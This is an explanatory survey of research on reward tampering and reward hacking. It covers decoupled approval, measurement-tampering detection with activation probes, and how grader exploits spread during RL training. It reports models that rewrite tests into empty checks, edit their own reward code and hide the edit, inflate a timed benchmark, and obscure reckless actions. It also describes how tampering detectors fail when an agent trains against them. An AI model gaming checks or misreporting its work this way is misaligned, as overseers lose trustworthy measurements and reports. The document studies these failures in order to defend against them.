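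The detector failed because the agent trained against it. Tampering that the detector missed still earned a high reward, so training made it more common. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent. This doesn't directly reward the agent for evading the detector, but designers who kept retraining until an agent passed would still select for evasion to some extent. They also suggest combining detection with a training method that doesn't reward undetected tampering.

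### Judging one action while taking another

Decoupled approval is such a method. In ordinary training, the action that corrupts the feedback is also the action that gets credit for it. A decoupled agent instead draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the judge about the other, k. The update changes the policy according to the feedback on k:

θ ← θ + α · (δ(k) + c) · ∇ ln π(k)

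Here δ(k) is the judge's true approval of k in the current state, and c is the corruption caused by carrying out a. The average update, leaving out the step size α, has two parts:

E[δ(k) · ∇ ln π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇ ln π(k)]

The second part is a product of two averages because a and k are independent, so the size of the corruption has no connection with which action the agent asked about. Its last factor is always zero:

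E[∇ ln π(k)] = Σ π(k) · ∇ ln π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities must add up to 1, so any change that raises some lowers others by the same total. The corruption therefore cancels, and the average update is the same as with uncorrupted feedback.

Suppose the office robot sweeps with probability 0.9 and covers its lens with probability 0.1. The judge scores sweeping 1 and covering 0, but a covered lens adds 10 to any score the robot receives. The table shows how each combination changes the weight for covering, before multiplying by the step size.

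| Action taken | Action judged | Probability | Feedback | Change in weight | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | Cover | 0.01 | 10 | +9.0 | +0.090 |
| Cover | Sweep | 0.09 | 11 | −1.1 | −0.099 |
| Sweep | Cover | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep | Sweep | 0.81 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.081 |

The contributions add up to −0.09, so covering becomes less likely. If the robot always asked about the action it took, the average change would be 0.1 × 10 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 = +0.81, and covering would become more likely. The cancellation holds only on average, and in one step out of a hundred the decoupled robot still gets a large push towards covering.

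In Unlock Door, the policy-gradient version of decoupled approval tampered in 6% of episodes, the same as the agent with true rewards, and its return of 13.7 was nearly as high. Uesato and colleagues also tested decoupled approval in 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and four actions each. It reached at least 80% of the judge's own return in all of them, while ordinary approval training did so in 35%. In a second REALab task, decoupling made no clear difference, but the judge in that task also penalised tampering, and the ordinary approval agents rarely tampered either.

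The proof assumes that an action adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the judge is considering. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real situations. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. Suppose that covering the lens adds an amount C only when the judge is asked about covering, perhaps because the robot has persuaded the supervisor that covered lenses are good. If p is the probability of covering, the average change in its weight is:

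p · (1 − p) · (p · C − 1)

When p is 0.1, covering gains whenever C is greater than 10. When p is 0.01, C must be greater than 100. Decoupling therefore still gives some protection if the agent rarely takes the corrupting action at first, as Uesato and colleagues suspected, but that protection weakens as the action becomes more common.

The judge also has to be accurate. The experiments used a judge network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so they tested the agents' incentives, not whether people could give this kind of feedback. A human judge would have to assess actions the agent never carried out and foresee their consequences.

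### Influence that an outer training loop can reveal

Myopic training is supposed to keep an agent from using its influence over later feedback. But developers often run a second training process around the first, for example to choose among several versions of an agent. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated whether the outer process can undo the myopia that the inner one trains into the agent.

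They distinguish three conditions. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the agent's score. It is revealed if the training method would lead an agent to learn that behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and experience; otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the agent behaves that way. Incentive diagrams show only whether an incentive is present.

In one of the tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. The table gives the reward at each step.

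| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

In an experiment by Krueger and colleagues, cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Cooperation stands for changing the environment to get more reward later, which the designers don't want. The inner learner uses REINFORCE and counts only the current reward, so it should always defect. When trained this way alone, learners almost always defected.

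The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. Learners in large populations with short intervals often came to cooperate, although neither the reward nor the learners' update rule had changed. A learner benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it may score well enough for population-based training to copy it.

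This happened even when the outer process compared scores after every step, and so looked no further ahead than the inner learners did. Krueger and colleagues think this is because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, so its reward tends to be higher. The same correlation led an ordinary Q-learning agent, with no outer process, to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only because the researchers had chosen a particular starting state and first memory. Otherwise it always learned to defect.

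Uesato and colleagues found a similar problem in decoupled Q-learning. At each step, the action the agent takes and the action it asks about are chosen independently, but both come from the same policy, which changes over time. When the policy favours tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so the inflated feedback tends to go to tampering. They corrected for this by making the update larger for actions that the agent seldom asks about. In a two-state test, the agent favoured the desired action most of the time in 98% of runs with the correction and in 15% without it.

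Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. A cooperating learner therefore improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, and gains no advantage over its competitors. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the original level, but it remained as high as 20% in one setting with only ten learners.

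The researchers also tested swapping in a more realistic simulation, a news site whose recommendations change what its users like and which users return. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate and also changed the users more, but swapping did not significantly reduce the changes in users. The researchers suggest that swapping isn't suitable there because the copies of the site grow apart and the best behaviour may differ between them. The simulation was crude, with ten types of user and ten types of article.

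Selection of this kind could also favour agents that falsify a log, even if the log plays no part in training. Suppose a company owns many office robots and each month copies the software of those whose movement logs show the most rooms swept. The robots aren't trained on these logs, but the copying would favour any robot that happened to add false entries.

### Newer agents in the old environments

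Language models bring prior knowledge to these environments. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds into text and gave four models only the grid, their own identity and the available actions. In the tomato environment, GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41, which is consistent with some use of the bucket. One Qwen model scored 5.01 on both.

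In the absent-supervisor environment, all four models preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini scored 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. An agent that ignored the supervisor and always crossed the yellow square would show a similar gap, averaging (47 + 17) / 2 = 32 on the visible reward and 17 on the hidden one. These results are therefore weak evidence that the untrained models were exploiting the supervisor's absence.

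Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored poorly on both measures, with no comparable gap between them. After training, the largest reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Always crossing would give a visible reward of only 32, so this model had probably learned to go around at least some of the time when the supervisor was present. Because of the cost, the researchers stopped this run before it had fully converged.

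Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the problem, and finer credit assignment did not help. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, saying that the models settled on the shortcut before discovering the safe path. Poor exploration can't be the whole explanation in this environment, because even an agent that had explored every path would get more visible reward from the shortcut when the supervisor was absent.

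*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) instead changes how the agent learns. Its method builds on the idea of judging plans by the current reward function. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both resulting policies by what the agent currently values, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

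In the absent-supervisor environment, the researchers first trained the agent with the supervisor always present, so it learned that crossing the yellow square was bad. When the agent later crossed without a penalty, the method predicted that learning from this experience would make it cross more often, and so rejected the experience. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten seeds each, the method performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the flaws in the reward.

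One of the robots was an arm with a hidden button that gave a bonus of 50 after the arm stayed within a small region for 15 consecutive frames. Random movement was unlikely to trigger it, but the ordinary learner found it anyway. This shows that a reward channel that takes several steps to reach is not safe just because random exploration would rarely reach it.

The method needs initial data without any hacking. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this data in versions where hacking was impossible. They could make these versions only because they already knew how the agent could hack. For the tomato environment, they also gave the method a model of the world in which the bucket did not distort the agent's view.

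In Camera Dropbox, a small grid environment from *MONA* (2025), the agent has to prepare its tampering. It gets a reward for every box it pushes into a hole, but the designers want only one box there. A camera watches the hole, and the agent can block it with a box before pushing every box in. *MONA* combines myopic training with approval from an overseer who considers long-term consequences. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) argues that both parts are necessary, because a myopic agent trained on ordinary reward can still stumble on tampering that is rewarded immediately, while an agent that plans far ahead can manipulate the approval. As in REALab, the original overseer was a simulation that already knew the best policy, and the 2026 paper treats learning the approval as an open problem.

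Designers can also try to put the reward out of the agent's reach. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) proposes this for language-model agents that run commands. As each action happens, a program that the agent cannot access signs a record of it cryptographically, and a separate verifier computes the reward from those records. The verifier doesn't rely on the agent's transcript, because the agent writes it and could claim to have run a test that it didn't run.

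## Datasets and cases of tampered measurements and logs

A signature can prove that nobody has altered a record since a program made it, but not that the record was true. If a robot glues a picture of a clean floor over its camera lens, the camera's signed image still shows a clean floor. People who train agents on such readings need a way to tell real successes from faked ones.

### Good readings without the outcome

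Roger and colleagues consider tasks whose outcome nobody can observe directly. Developers take several measurements instead, and training reinforces actions that make all of them look good, including actions that don't achieve the outcome.

The problem comes from a thought experiment by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a diamond sits in a vault, and a machine-learning system predicts what the vault's cameras will see. When it predicts images of a diamond, the system's owner wants to know whether the prediction is based on the diamond staying in the vault or on someone tampering with the cameras.

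Roger and colleagues turned this into four text datasets. Each example contains a description of a situation, several yes-or-no measurements (m₁ to m_k) and a true outcome (y). Every measurement is positive in both real and faked successes, but the outcome is positive only in real ones. Detection methods have no access to y for the examples they classify.

The detector gets a set of trusted examples, on which the measurements always equal y. For the office robot, these might come from evenings when the supervisor stayed and watched. Roger and colleagues suggest that developers could collect them while a model is still imitating human demonstrations, because people understand what it is doing at that stage and might not after reinforcement learning. The trusted examples contain no tampering, so the detector can't learn from them what tampering looks like.

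| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | A faked success | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in a list after a short program runs | Checks of shine, hardness and the word "Diamond" | A rock as hard as a diamond takes its place, and the program alters the other two checks | Programs built from actions that can't fool the checks |
| Generated stories | A fictional AI reaches a profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | The AI plans to deceive the auditor on all three | Simpler stories in basic English |
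| Text properties | A passage meets the last condition on a list | Whether an edited version has positive emotions, predictions and film references | Other conditions trigger edits that add all three | Lists without these lookalike edits |
| Function correctness | A function does what its description requires | Five to ten tests | A function that should add two numbers doubles the first, and every test uses two equal numbers | Functions of at most four lines |

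The researchers produced the examples in advance, using templates, existing programming problems and language models, so no agent learned to tamper in this work. The datasets test whether an outsider can detect tampering, and provide no evidence that an agent would discover how to tamper.

The function that doubles its input gives a wrong answer that passes the tests, but it doesn't interfere with them, so it is closer to exploiting a badly specified task than to tampering. A reader of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a forum post about the datasets, complained that this distinction was too unclear and doubted that anyone can build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. Roger and colleagues limit their hopes to concrete, short-term outcomes, such as whether a power plant generates electricity. They accept that the approach may fail for research whose value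 people can't judge until it is finished.

### Detecting tampering from internal activations

All the main methods start with a language model trained to predict the measurements. As the model reads an example x, its internal activations include a list of numbers, h(x). Several methods then train a probe, a simple classifier that takes h(x) as input.

The obvious approach is to train a probe on the trusted examples. But the readings and the outcome always agree there, so the probe could learn to recognise either one. Roger and colleagues' most successful method uses failed tampering instead. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a rock that is hard but dull. The hardness check passes and the shine check fails, which suggests that something is wrong. The method trains this probe:

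p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

The function σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. Training adjusts w and b so that p is near 1 for trusted examples and near 0 for untrusted examples whose readings disagree. The probe then scores the untrusted examples whose readings are all good. The method works if successful and failed tampering have similar effects on the activations.

Another method trains a probe to separate trusted successes from apparent successes in the untrusted data, on the assumption that faked ones will look stranger than real ones. A third first removes information about the readings:

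h′ = h − (h · d) d

The unit vector d points from the average activations for examples with a bad reading to the average for examples with all good readings. A probe trained on h′ has to use other information, ideally about the outcome. But if most apparent successes are real, d also points partly towards the outcome, so removing it discards some of the information about the outcome. That may be why this method did best on the diamond data when faked successes were common.

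A fourth method retrains the whole model. The model learns to predict each measurement from all the data, but when it learns to predict whether all the measurements are good, the training leaves out untrusted examples where they are all good. This gives the model less opportunity to connect signs of tampering with a good result.

### Scores and failures

The researchers score each method by its AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier for detecting influence, which here shows how well the method tells real successes from faked ones. The failed-tampering probe originally scored 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories, but Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) got 0.985 and 0.961 when they repeated the test in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They suspect the differences come from small variations in how the predictors were initialised and trained,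 and warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

A detector with a high AUROC can still reject many real successes. If the scores of real and faked successes follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that stops 95% of the fakes would also reject 55% of the real successes at an AUROC of 0.86, 25% at 0.95, and about 8% at 0.985.

On the diamond data, four methods beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues say in some places that these methods nearly matched a probe trained on the true outcomes, but in another that they did much worse. On text properties, the failed-tampering probe beat the baselines but did much worse than the probe trained on the true outcomes. On function correctness, no method beat the baselines. The measurements in these last two datasets were harder to predict, and they often disagreed for reasons other than tampering, such as an ordinary bug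 that makes a function fail some tests and pass others.

The probe also failed on a variant of the stories in which the researchers added a passage saying whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. They suggest that the probe had learned to predict whether an overseer would find evidence, rather than whether tampering had happened. Such a probe would miss tampering that nobody notices. Training the entire model to predict evidence of tampering worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.9 and 0.95.

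None of these detectors was tested against an agent trying to evade it. In the block-pushing simulation described earlier, a detector that had caught every test case failed once an agent trained against it. Roger and colleagues recommend running that kind of experiment next.

### Detection without failed attempts

Daniels and colleagues' method, ACE, works without examples of failed tampering attempts, which a skilled agent might never leave behind. It trains two classifiers on the trusted examples, where "the diamond is there" and "the readings are good" are either both true or both false. It then trains them to disagree on a fraction of the unlabelled examples, choosing those on which they already disagree most. Ideally, one classifier learns to detect whether the diamond is there and the other whether the readings are good.

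ACE came within 0.01 of the failed-tampering probe on the diamonds and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories, without using any untrusted measurements. But ACE requires someone to choose the minimum fraction of examples on which the classifiers should disagree. The researchers set it to 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted examples were faked successes, whereas a developer wouldn't normally know how often an agent tampers. The classifiers might also come to disagree about something irrelevant.

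Related work on detecting unusual processing inside models has had mixed results. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes language models trained to answer questions properly for some named characters and by an unreliable rule for others. The detectors learned from easy questions answered properly, and were then tested on spotting the unreliable rule on hard questions with new names. The best average AUROC was 0.87, or 0.94 when the detector could also use the unlabelled test examples. Detection was almost perfect on some datasets and poor on others. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, similarly found no detector that worked across all models and tasks, though they think the technique may be good enough for low-stakes uses. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compares examples by how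 they depend on the network's parameters, but this method still needs a set of trusted examples.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tests a monitor that looks for reward hacking while a model is writing its answer. The monitor learned only from models whose training data contained either no reward hacking or only reward hacking, and was tested on models trained on data in which 5% to 90% of the examples showed it. The tested models had learned to hack from ready-made examples, so this setup also can't show how a model would discover a hack. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) is more realistic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, labelled 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks, because such data for testing monitors were not publicly available. Only the unprompted cases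 could show a model finding a hack by itself.

### Does the model separate the reading from the outcome?

On the stories, a probe trained on the true outcomes was almost perfect, even though the researchers had trained the underlying model to predict only the text and the readings. The model's activations therefore contained information about the outcome that the readings alone did not give, but this doesn't show that the model used it. A language model that has read about a forged bank website may well represent the forgery regardless of what it is predicting.

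The other datasets also call for caution. A model could predict the result of each test of a function by checking only the lines that the test runs, without representing whether the whole function is correct. In the diamond programs, the researchers replaced Python keywords and common words with random letters. Detection scores stayed similar, which suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in the generated data, not on prior knowledge of Python.

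In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with a grader whose tests it could exploit. At different points in training, they showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each was correct and whether the tests would accept it. They found one direction in its activations for assessing correctness and another for predicting acceptance. These appeared after about 22 and 43 training steps respectively, long before frequent hacking began at about step 164. On held-out examples, the directions had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.90.

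These scores measure how well the directions predicted other language models' ratings of the model's answers, not whether the solutions were correct. The questions also mentioned the grader, which could have prompted the model to make a distinction it doesn't normally make. But at least some of this information affects what the model does, since removing these two directions, along with a third for reasoning about exploits, cut hacking by 26 percentage points and lowered coding accuracy only from 0.61 to 0.59.

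The model's written reasoning also changed. At step 40, it described 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions and 11% as wrong. By step 200, it described 14% as correct and 74% as wrong. This is evidence that a model can learn to distinguish passing the tests from being correct, and it is better evidence than the tampering datasets provide.

### A speed score from a frontier evaluation

Anthropic described a real case in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports how the company tested the model. One evaluation scored the model by how much it sped up a training program. The model found a function that ran outside the timed portion and moved the relevant computation there, so the timed portion only had to look up the result.

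The clock still measured the timed portion accurately, but its reading no longer showed how long the whole job took. This seems to count as input tampering under Everitt and Hutter's test, because the designers clearly meant the timed portion to include the work. Anthropic had not seen earlier models use this hack in these evaluations, and it excluded the affected trials from the final scores.

In this case, unlike in the four datasets, a model found a gap between a measurement and an outcome and acted on it. The case doesn't show how the model came to do this. Earlier training might have rewarded similar tricks, or the model might have worked this one out from general knowledge of software.

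The card also describes Mythos Preview getting a better timing by rerunning unchanged code. A user had asked it to make some code faster. After finishing the optimisation, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. Anthropic says that outlier was about two standard deviations from the norm. If the timings followed a bell curve, 100 runs of unchanged code would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one reading that low.

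### Logs

There is very little evidence about logs. No agent in the experiments discussed so far learned from experience that its actions changed a record kept of it. In role-play tests such as Log Falsification, the prompt tells the model about the log. These tests can show whether a model will falsify a log it knows about, but not whether it would have discovered the log or its own influence over it.

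A few observations come from real use. *Claude Mythos system card preview*, a post about the card, quotes a passage about cases in which the model took reckless measures to complete a difficult task. Anthropic says that in rare cases earlier versions seemed to obscure that they had done this. This suggests that a model can make an account of its own actions less accurate, but not that it learned to do so from the effects on a log.

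A model's written reasoning can also serve as a log if people read it to monitor the model. Beigi and colleagues found that the model's written reasoning left out about a third of the recognition of exploits that direct questions revealed. The reward in their experiment depended only on the tests, so training did not directly reward this omission. The reasoning was an incomplete record, but the gap isn't evidence that the model learned to hide anything.

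A small simulation could test whether agents learn how their actions affect a log before its entries affect their reward. Two groups of agents would learn the same task, with an action available that alters the log but doesn't affect the reward. Only one group could read the log. The researchers would then hide it from both groups and begin rewarding certain entries. If the agents that had been able to read the log learned to produce those entries faster, they had probably already learned how their actions affected it. For a fair comparison, both groups would need to have tried the action equally often before the researchers began rewarding entries.

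## Training experiments in which language models can change or exploit a code grader

When a language model learns to write programs, its reward often comes from a code grader, a program that runs tests on each answer. The model may be able to exploit the grader by altering the tests or by writing a program that passes them without doing the task. Because the grader applies the same rule every time, an exploit that works once will usually work again. How soon an exploit becomes common during training depends partly on how often the model tries it at the start.

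### How long a rare exploit takes to spread

A small calculation shows why the starting rate matters. It is an illustration, not an experiment. Suppose a model has two options for every task. It can solve the task honestly for a reward of 1 or use an exploit for a reward of 10. A single adjustable number, θ, sets the probability p of the exploit. The average policy-gradient update raises θ by αΔp(1 − p), where α is the step size and Δ is the reward gap, here 9. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so:

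dp/dt = αΔp²(1 − p)²

Here t counts update steps. One factor of p appears because the model has to sample the exploit before reward can favour it. The other appears because a change in θ barely moves a probability that is close to zero. Starting from p₀, the number of steps until the exploit becomes the majority choice is:

T = [ 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) ] / (αΔ)

With a step size of 0.1, an exploit that the model tries 1% of the time takes over after about 120 steps. One that it tries 0.01% of the time needs about 11,100. For rare exploits the first term dominates, so halving the starting rate roughly doubles the wait. (If each option had its own weight, as in the office robot's policy, both times would be half as long.)

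These figures describe average updates, but in real training a model learns from sampled answers. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. With eight answers per group and a model that initially uses the exploit in 0.01% of its answers, only about one group in 1,250 contains the exploit, and the other groups provide no evidence that it earns a higher reward.

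GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of 16 uses the exploit and the rest all earn the same reward, the exploit's adjusted reward is √15, or about 3.9, whether it earned 9 more than the others or 0.9 more. If half the group uses it, each of those answers gets an adjusted reward of 1. A rare exploit is therefore reinforced more strongly per sample than a common one, an effect the formula leaves out.

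Real models also have more than two options. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions. When the best action started with a probability of 5% and another with 1%, training came close to the best policy within 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped, training first moved towards an inferior action and took more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. Updates that follow worse-than-average actions can make the most likely action even more likely and, at first, make the best action rarer. If the exploit is the action with the highest reward, a moderately successful honest method could keep the model from adopting it for a long time.

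### Starting rates in real training runs

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides the most direct test of starting rates, using a harmless exploit. A one-billion-parameter Llama model learned to write stories about an ancient forest, and part of its reward depended on whether the story contained a certain word. The model wasn't told about this rule, so it could learn the rule only by happening to use the word. The last column below gives the formula's prediction, scaled to match the result for "midnight".

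| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Steps until half the stories used it | Steps predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 4 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 56 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 84 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 161 |

Rarer words took longer, as the formula predicts, but the effect was weaker than predicted. "Tuesday" was about 50 times rarer than "forgotten" and took roughly ten times as long, compared with the 38 times the formula gives. The starting rates are also uncertain. For the three rarest words, they match counts of three, two and one in 640 stories, so the true rates could be several times higher or lower.

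Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare for training to find. The table supports this only down to a rate of about one story in 600. A model is also much more likely to write "Tuesday" by accident than to write working code that defeats a grader.

*Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025) used a code grader to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on LeetCode programming problems. The prompt named the function that would test the answer but did not say that an answer could interfere with it. Before training, the model interfered with this function, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. Each training step used 256 answers, so such an answer came up about once every four steps. The exploit became common after 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained models used it on 79% of test problems. The two-action example would give about 1,250 steps for this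 starting rate, but its step size is arbitrary, so only comparisons between starting rates can test the formula.

Larger models from the same family did not repeat this result. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and clues in the problem descriptions. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The researchers suspect that these models don't readily carry a tendency to exploit from one problem to another. The variety of exploits probably mattered too, because most successes reinforced a trick that would fail on the next problem, whereas a single exploit that works everywhere becomes more likely on every problem each time it succeeds.

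### Predicting the onset

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of exploitation before training began, defining onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers use an exploit. In 325 training runs with two sizes of Qwen3, the starting exploit rate did not determine when onset came. One model with a higher starting rate took longer to reach onset than a model with a lower one. The same model could also reach onset at very different times, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per prompt. More answers per prompt tended to bring onset earlier, as you would expect if the delay comes partly from waiting for a rare exploit to appear.

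Their simulator keeps three probabilities for each problem, for a correct answer, an exploiting answer and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of answers and then updates the probabilities. In simplified form:

S_{t+1} ∝ g(B_t) ⊙ S_t + h(B_t)

S_t holds the probabilities for all the problems, B_t is the batch of answers, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The function g strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has, and h adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so rewarding an exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on the others. The two-action formula leaves out this effect, which is one reason to expect it to fail for real models.

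Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the median onset for eight new ways of training the four-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 11.3%. Estimating the median from five real runs of each gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs varied so much.

The researchers also used the simulator to help choose four problem orders that delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four baseline orders. The common easy-to-hard order led to an earlier onset than many alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that hard problems late in training produce few correct answers to compete with the exploit.

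All the predictions were for the same pool of problems as the runs used to fit the simulator, and those runs already contained exploits that a detector could recognise. The simulator can therefore estimate when a known exploit will spread, but not whether a model will find one during training that nobody has noticed.

### When honest answers earn too little

Prime Intellect tested how the difficulty of a visible writing task affects how quickly a model learns to exploit a hidden reward for the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every writing rule to earn any visible reward, it almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half of its answers after 38 training steps. Reaching that level took 77 steps when the visible reward was an average over seven rules, which let the model improve gradually. It took 47 steps when the task had only the easiest rule. The model satisfied that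 rule from the start, so using "silver" was again the main way to earn more reward.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied the same competition with models that could rewrite their tests. They trained Phi-4-mini (about four billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B (about three billion) on medium and hard LeetCode problems. An answer earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests. The researchers never prompted the models to rewrite the tests.

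Training went through three phases:

- **Steps 0 to 10:** Many answers rewrote the tests, but the new tests were still genuine checks, and the models' own solutions usually failed them.
- **Steps 10 to 25:** The models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- **After step 25:** They went back to rewriting the tests, this time with replacements that checked nothing.

Both models followed the same course with five random seeds. They often tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but during training they still had to find a rewrite that worked. Counting every attempt in the starting rate can therefore make an exploit look closer to becoming the dominant behavior than it is.

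To find out why the models returned to rewriting tests, Wu and Tang gave them easier problems. Phi-4-mini kept solving these and never returned to rewriting tests, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, did. They also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update. Lowering this limit in stages from 50 to 10 made both models return to the exploit sooner. Since the exploit itself stayed the same, this is good evidence that the models returned to it because they earned too little reward from honest solutions.

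Difficulty has a similar effect on models that have finished training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching log files and speeding up code. All 13 took shortcuts more often on the harder versions of the tasks, which required more honest work but left the same shortcuts available. The rate for OpenAI's o3, for example, rose from 11.8% to 19.6%.

### What earlier training supplies

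Earlier training can make a model more likely to try an exploit for the first time. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language-model assistants on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, from flattery, such as agreeing with a user's politics, to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. In a final task, used only for testing, the model could edit the code that computed its own reward.

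After training on the full series, a model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts. In 7 of those, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts.

No update had rewarded that edit, so the model must have carried over something more general from the earlier tasks and combined it with what it knew about code. Training on those tasks raised the starting rate to about 0.14%. In the two-action example, an exploit that starts at that rate takes over after about 820 steps. The untrained model's true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.003%, and an exploit starting at that rate would need about 37,000 steps.

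In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a Claude model on documents describing ways to exploit a grader, and then on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to use the exploits and later misbehaved in unrelated settings, for instance by cooperating with malicious users.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. They generated about 70,000 news articles, blog posts and research papers describing three exploits. After training on these documents, two Olmo models learned to exploit the graders in both of their runs, while two GPT-OSS models did not in either run. When the prompt described the exploits and asked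 the models not to use them, all four models learned to use them in most runs.

The documents taught the models about the exploits but mostly did not make them more likely to try one before reinforcement learning. To get the models to start using the exploits, Golechha and colleagues also had to encourage exploration, partly by sampling more answers per prompt. The exploits did not work in the comparison runs, so those runs can't show whether the Olmo models would have found them without the documents.

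*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes a clearer comparison, using a puzzle in which the model has to combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model writes to both a solution file and a test file, so it can solve the puzzle or change what the tests check. In reinforcement learning without any preparation, two of eight models learned to exploit their access to the test file, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

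The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every answer that passed the tests, as developers often do, so the data included about 1.2% that passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but most took up the exploit within 100 steps. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually cheated in 96% of its answers. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

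One of those smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B, had a low cheating rate partly because its fine-tuning data contained too few examples of cheating. When they made up at least 5% of a fine-tuning set of 2,000 answers, the rate reached about 80%. In another run, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and left the reinforcement learning unchanged. The model then hardly ever cheated, which strongly suggests that those few examples, rather than the reward alone, had led it to the exploit.

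The examples may also have taught Qwen2.5-7B which exploit to use. It nearly always disabled the check, as some of o4-mini's answers had done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The difference in model size could also explain some of this difference in behavior.

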